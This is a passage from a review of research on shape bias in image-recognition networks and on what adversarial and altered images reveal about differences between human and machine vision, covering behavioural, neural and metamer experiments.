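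The units inside these networks seem less tuned to shape than the networks' answers suggest. After adversarial training, more units responded to textures and colours and fewer to whole objects. Chen and colleagues concluded that the units had become general detectors of simple patterns, which the network could use to recognise either shape or texture. They also suggested that smoother filters block fine noise. By their measure, the filters became much smoother in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not in ResNet-50, which had the highest shape bias, so smoother filters can't fully explain that bias.

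Kim and colleagues reached a different conclusion from 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s. On the original cue-conflict images, these networks favoured shape significantly more than a baseline network did (p = 0.00005). On REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape and texture in separate images, they showed no significant shift (p = 0.49). Adversarial training also did not make the networks more sensitive to either cue.

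Kim and colleagues had decided beforehand that adversarial training should not affect either cue, and they used the absence of a shift as evidence that their benchmark works. The benchmark result is therefore not independent evidence that there was no shift. The test found no significant difference, but with only 12 networks it could have missed a moderate one.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Chen and colleagues left out photographs that either network misclassified, which hides the general loss of accuracy from adversarial training. Kim and colleagues' scores include that loss. Kim and colleagues also used white contours on black as their shape images, and a network that has learned to ignore fine detail may do worse on thin lines than on solid silhouettes. Testing the same networks on both kinds of image, with and without the photographs they originally misclassified, would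 show how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

Even the favourable results do not show that adversarial training makes networks use global shape more, because tests with silhouettes and shuffled tiles cannot distinguish global shape from local shape. When Doshi and colleagues kept the pieces the same and changed only their arrangement, adversarial training made little or no difference to the score.

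## Whether adversarial images show that human and machine vision differ

The argument from adversarial images is that networks and people must recognise objects by different means, because a small change to a photograph makes a network give a wrong answer while people still see what was there before. This assumes that such changes do not affect people, and that the same images would fool any two systems that saw in the same way. Several experiments since 2018 have tested the first assumption. The second is harder to test, because experimenters can search a network directly for its weak points but cannot do the same with a person.

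The claim that people are unaffected by adversarial images must not be true by definition. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if adversarial examples were defined as images on which networks and people disagree, none could fool a person. So they count any answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people give to the unaltered photograph.

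### Brief glimpses of altered photographs

Elsayed and colleagues had 38 people sort photographs into one of two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns. They computed the adversarial changes to the photographs on ten convolutional networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They added a layer in front of each network that blurs the image roughly as the eye does, so that the changes could not depend on detail too fine for people to see. Pixel values changed by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels. People could notice this, but with enough time they still generally named the original object.

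A visible change might cause errors just by degrading the picture. To check this, the researchers also added the same changes to the photographs upside down. The upside-down changes altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors with the upright changes than with the upside-down ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

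Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, appear to report the same data. They give the increase in errors as 4 to 9 percentage points, with an effect size of 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They also question the upside-down control, because a change computed for a particular photograph may cover a dog's muzzle when the change is upright but miss it when the change is upside down. When the cat and dog task had no time limit, people still made slightly more errors with upright changes (13.5% against 8.9%), so hidden features may explain part of the effect.

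Another of Elsayed and colleagues' experiments largely avoids this problem. They took an image that belonged to neither of two classes, such as an aeroplane when the classes were "cat" and "dog", altered it towards one of them, and made people choose between the two. People chose the intended class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Hiding parts of an aeroplane should not make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the changes must have contained something that people associate with the intended class.

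### Guessing the machine's label

People can often pick out the label that a network gave to one of the meaningless images Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. These images seem to make a stronger case for a difference, because people see no object in them. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had recognised something in each image and asked them to guess what. When the options were AlexNet's label and a label from another image in the set, people chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results were broadly similar across eight experiments with five kinds of image, including one in which the researchers just asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

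Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this share can be high even when agreement is low. In the experiments with 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guessed would match one label on average, so matching two was enough to count as agreement. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who matched exactly one. The probability that a person who guesses will match $k$ labels is

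$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k} \left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^k \left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

If people guessed at random, 37.2% would match the machine's label on exactly one image and 26.4% on two or more. The measure counts half of the first group and all of the second as agreeing with the machine, so guessing alone would produce 45% agreement (18.6 + 26.4). The real figures were 88% and 90%, so people were not just guessing, but none of the 335 participants matched AlexNet on half of the images or more.

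Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated average agreement. The last column below shows this agreement corrected for guessing, $(A - c)/(1 - c)$, where $A$ is the agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance. If people either knew the machine's label or picked at random, the corrected figure is the share of images for which they knew it.

| Images and task | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
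|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, against a random label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterns, against the network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterns, guessing the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
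| Photographs with noise in one corner | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

Agreement also varied between images. With 48 labels to choose from, people matched AlexNet's label no more often than chance on 21 of the 48 images. They agreed with it often on a few images that plainly resemble the labelled object, such as one that AlexNet labelled "chain-link fence". For many others, they seem to have relied on a colour or a curve that fits several labels. Still, AlexNet's label was among people's five most frequent choices for 63% of the images, against about 10% by chance, so most of the images contained some cue to the label that people could use.

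Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In one, participants chose between AlexNet's label and three alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, AlexNet had labelled an image with a bright orange curve "volcano", so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time on average, barely above the 25% expected by chance (d = 0.30), compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random (d = 1.54). The researchers picked the alternatives by eye to be hard for people, which must have lowered the score, but anyone who saw a volcano in the image would still have had little trouble rejecting "table lamp".

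Another experiment compared two images for each of ten labels, one that other people had judged most like the object and one they had judged least like it. Agreement was far above chance for the best images (d = 2.01) and below chance for the worst (d = 0.99). Selecting the images this way made some difference in agreement almost inevitable. But the network was equally confident about both sets, so its confidence did not depend on the features that made an image look like the object to people.

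The researchers also generated new images resembling television static, which AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled confidently. They asked people which of three such images contained a given object. People's choices agreed with the network's labels only at chance level, and agreement wasn't reliably higher for any single image. Zhou and Firestone's result with eight static images therefore doesn't hold for static images in general.

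Networks can disagree with one another about adversarial images, so their disagreement with people might not show that human and machine vision differ. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with 20 images on which ten networks almost always agreed. When the alternatives shared visible features with the image, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance (d = 0.31), so the networks evidently had something in common that people did not share.

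The two groups disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone themselves thought it unlikely that people truly recognised most of the images. Their experiments show that people can often find some resemblance between an image and the machine's label, and the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues show that this resemblance is seldom enough to identify the object.

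### Small changes and unlimited viewing time

Veerabadran and colleagues returned to altered photographs, with changes of only 2 to 16 brightness levels and no time limit. They showed people two versions of one photograph side by side. For example, both might show an omelette, one altered so that networks would favour "cat" and the other so that they would favour "truck". People sometimes had to choose the more cat-like picture and sometimes the more truck-like one. This is a good design because, if one picture merely looked blurrier or more distorted, people would have no reason to change their choice when the question changed.

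The 389 participants chose the intended picture more often than chance, by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points across all sizes of change. With changes of 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time (d = 0.18), while a network that had not been used to compute the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Corrected for guessing as before, the scores are 4% for people and 71% for the network. Inattention may have lowered the human score, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

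Changes that fool networks can therefore affect people too. But a tiny bias in choosing between two nearly identical pictures is very different from mistaking an omelette for a cat. People can pick up some of the information in these changes, but it hardly ever determines what they see.

Veerabadran and colleagues used a convolutional network and a self-attention network of nearly equal accuracy to alter pictures, then asked people which altered picture looked more like the intended class. People strongly favoured the self-attention network's pictures (d = 0.91). That network had a slightly higher shape bias (46.9% against 41.7%), and its changes followed edges more closely. The researchers concluded that relying on shape brings a network closer to human perception. That may be right, but the two networks differ in other ways, and edge strength correlated at only 0.16 with people's choices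 on individual pictures. A change along an edge can also alter local shape without affecting global shape.

### Changes computed with robust networks

The results are very different when the changes come from networks trained to resist attacks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ResNet-50s to alter photographs from nine animal categories. They showed each picture to people for 200 milliseconds, without a noise pattern afterwards, and limited the $L_2$ size of the change to 30 at most in their main comparisons. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, the largest change would shift each value by

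$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 20 brightness steps. For comparison, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people recognising the object.

With the largest changes to the images, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed the changes at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the intended animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no measurable effect. The results varied little for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so they do not depend on a brief glimpse.

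Gaziv and colleagues call such nearby images "wormholes" between categories. It is less clear whether these images fool people. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), who include some of the same researchers, note in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* that with an $L_2$ limit above 20, one can easily change people's answers without any network by pasting a small picture of another object into the photograph. If the robust network in effect paints a frog's features over a dog, a person who answers "frog" is not obviously wrong.

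The experiment shows that robust networks respond to many features that people also use, because image changes computed with these networks steered people's answers well. For the same effect, the changes had to be about twice as large for people as for a separately trained robust network. The difference between people and ordinary networks was far greater. Since changing only the training shrinks the difference this much, it cannot be a difference between brains and convolutional networks as such. The images that fool an ordinary ResNet-50 are therefore evidence about a particular way of training networks.

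A network can share features with people in this sense without relying on global shape, and adversarial training hardly changed networks' scores on Doshi and colleagues' anagrams.

### Attacks on neurons in monkeys

Guo and colleagues attacked visual neurons themselves. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, where other recordings had found texture-like coding. If $r(x)$ is a site's response to image $x$ and $\sigma$ is how much that response normally varies between images, the site's sensitivity to changes of size $\varepsilon$ is

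$$\tilde{s}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma} \, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon} \left| r(x) - r(x + d) \right| \right]$$

A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst change moves the response as much as the response typically varies between photographs. The same measure works for a unit in a network.

Because nobody can compute which image change would most disrupt a living neuron's response, the researchers fitted a network to the recordings, computed changes that should strongly affect its simulation of each recording site, and showed the altered images to the monkey. They repeated this over six days, refitting the network to the new recordings each time. Between the second and sixth days, the smallest changes became 2.7 times as effective. A better model might have found even more effective changes, so the measured sensitivity is a lower limit.

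The neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. An $L_2$ change of about 2.5 could make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. Changes of size 1 also had measurable effects, though turning a single pixel from black to white is a larger change, of size $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. When people were asked whether an image with such a size-1 change was identical to the original, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

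It is puzzling that small changes to an image can disturb these neurons so much yet barely affect what people see. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate vision may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects such errors by combining the responses of many neurons or at a later stage of processing. Some form of correction is plausible, because each attack targeted one site and may have left most others unaffected. The study was small and did not test whether the monkey misidentified anything, but it shows that robust behaviour does not require individually robust neurons. A network's errors are therefore weaker evidence that its internal features differ from the brain's.

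### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Adversarial examples reveal cases in which a network separates two images that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the opposite, images that a network treats as the same although people see them as quite different. They call these model metamers. (In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical.)

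The researchers start with random noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same activity as a photograph at some stage of a network. If $F$ gives the activity at that stage, $x$ is the photograph and $x'$ is the new image, the procedure minimises

$$\frac{\lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert}{\lVert F(x) \rVert}$$

Two images are metamers for a network if they produce the same activity at one of its stages. Later stages receive only this activity, so their responses match too, and the network gives both images the same label. A BagNet would treat two pictures in much this way if they were made from the same patches in different arrangements. If a network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise all of its metamers.

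Groups of about 20 people sorted the metamers of ten vision networks into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early stages, but by the latest stages their accuracy was close to the 6.25% expected by chance. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. People also struggled to recognize late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels.

Training a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet on Stylized-ImageNet raised their shape bias but did not make their metamers any easier to recognise. The appearance of the metamers also suggests that texture is not the full explanation. If a network recognised cats by something people would call fur, its metamers should contain visible fur. Instead they look like noise, which fits better with the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

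Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, but training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than photographs. Across 25 such networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099).

Feather and colleagues found that people had most trouble with the metamers that other networks also failed to recognise. Much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable is therefore specific to the network it was made from, and two networks could fail to recognise each other's metamers. The result is strong evidence that no tested network accurately models human object recognition, but weaker evidence that people and networks differ in general.

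### Whether the comparison is fair

An attacker can compute the most damaging change to an image for a network, but no one can do this for a person. Gaziv and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing people with a second network, which had not been used to compute the changes. *MAME*, whose full title describes "metamer exploration with human perceptual feedback", instead uses people's responses in the search. Neither approach gives an experimenter the access to a brain that an attacker has to a network.

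An image that changes a network's answer but not people's shows that the network responds to something people do not, however the experimenter found the image. It does not show that people have no similar weak points, because experimenters have less access to people and have not searched them as thoroughly. Visual illusions are also artificial, and psychologists value them because they reveal how vision works. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* similarly defends adversarial images as a tool for finding functional differences between networks and the brain, while accepting that networks can still help to explain the brain.

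Even the modest conclusion that human and machine vision differ requires more than one fooled network. Nakkiran's attacks fooled one network but barely affected others with the same design and training data, and this doesn't show that those networks process images by different means. People's responses must therefore differ from networks' responses by more than the networks' responses differ from each other. Dujmović and colleagues' images meet this standard, since ten networks agreed on them and people did not. Veerabadran and colleagues' image changes also meet it, since they affected an independent network far more than they affected people.

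Zhou and Firestone offer a different defence of the networks. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one. A classifier's output can't express that distinction, so its label may mean only that the image resembles the object. This defence works well for an orange blob labelled "bagel", but not for an altered photograph of a dog labelled "ostrich", because the picture still looks much more like a dog than an ostrich.

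For such photographs, they point instead to the limits of human eyesight. Some changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so people's failure to respond to them is not evidence of how people recognise objects. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance applies here, because two systems might use the same rules and still give different answers if one receives finer detail. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because a single algorithm produced both images that people could interpret and images that they couldn't, and other attacks visibly change an object's colours or pose. Their reply works for those attacks, but it doesn't settle how far limited eyesight explains why the smallest changes affect networks and not people.

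Buckner asks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* whether people would use the networks' features if they could see them. Some of these features may be real patterns that human vision misses, and others may be artefacts of how a camera or a network processes its input. Artefacts can still be useful. A lens flare, for example, shows roughly where the sun is, even though it is not an object in the scene. In either case networks and people differ, but the difference is a fault in the network only if the feature is a bad guide for the task.

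In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argued that researchers put too much weight on how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour across large sets of images, and that a good model should explain experiments that vary one factor to test a hypothesis. By that standard, an artificial image is a fair test if it isolates such a factor. In a commentary, Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network does not refute the rest. The results with robust networks support this reply, since changing only the training brought a ResNet-50 much closer to people, but they are not evidence that the ordinary ResNet-50 is a good model of human vision.

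### Photographs that networks misread without any alteration

Ordinary photographs can show whether networks and people still differ when nobody has constructed an image to fool either. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues assembled ImageNet-A by collecting natural photographs and keeping ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified. This selection still targets a network, and it guarantees that the ResNet-50 fails on ImageNet-A. Such a selection can make one of two equally good systems look much worse. If each system classifies 90% of photographs correctly and their mistakes are independent, then on the photographs that the first system misses, it scores 0% and the second scores 90%.

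The failures of other networks are more informative, because the photographs were not chosen for those networks' errors. Most of these networks still did badly. If their mistakes were independent of the ResNet-50's, they should have done about as well on these photographs as on any others. People can identify the objects in the photographs, so the networks share mistakes that people do not make. In Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison, networks and people also tended to get different images wrong, even though the researchers had not selected the images for a network's errors.

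People and networks therefore differ even when no one searches for adversarial changes. But the cause is hard to identify from natural photographs, because their backgrounds, viewpoints, lighting and surfaces all vary together. A network that misclassifies an upturned chair may be missing its shape, or it may be relying on the carpet underneath. Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison counts against a simple explanation in terms of shape, because the networks that improved most on ImageNet-A were strongly biased towards texture.
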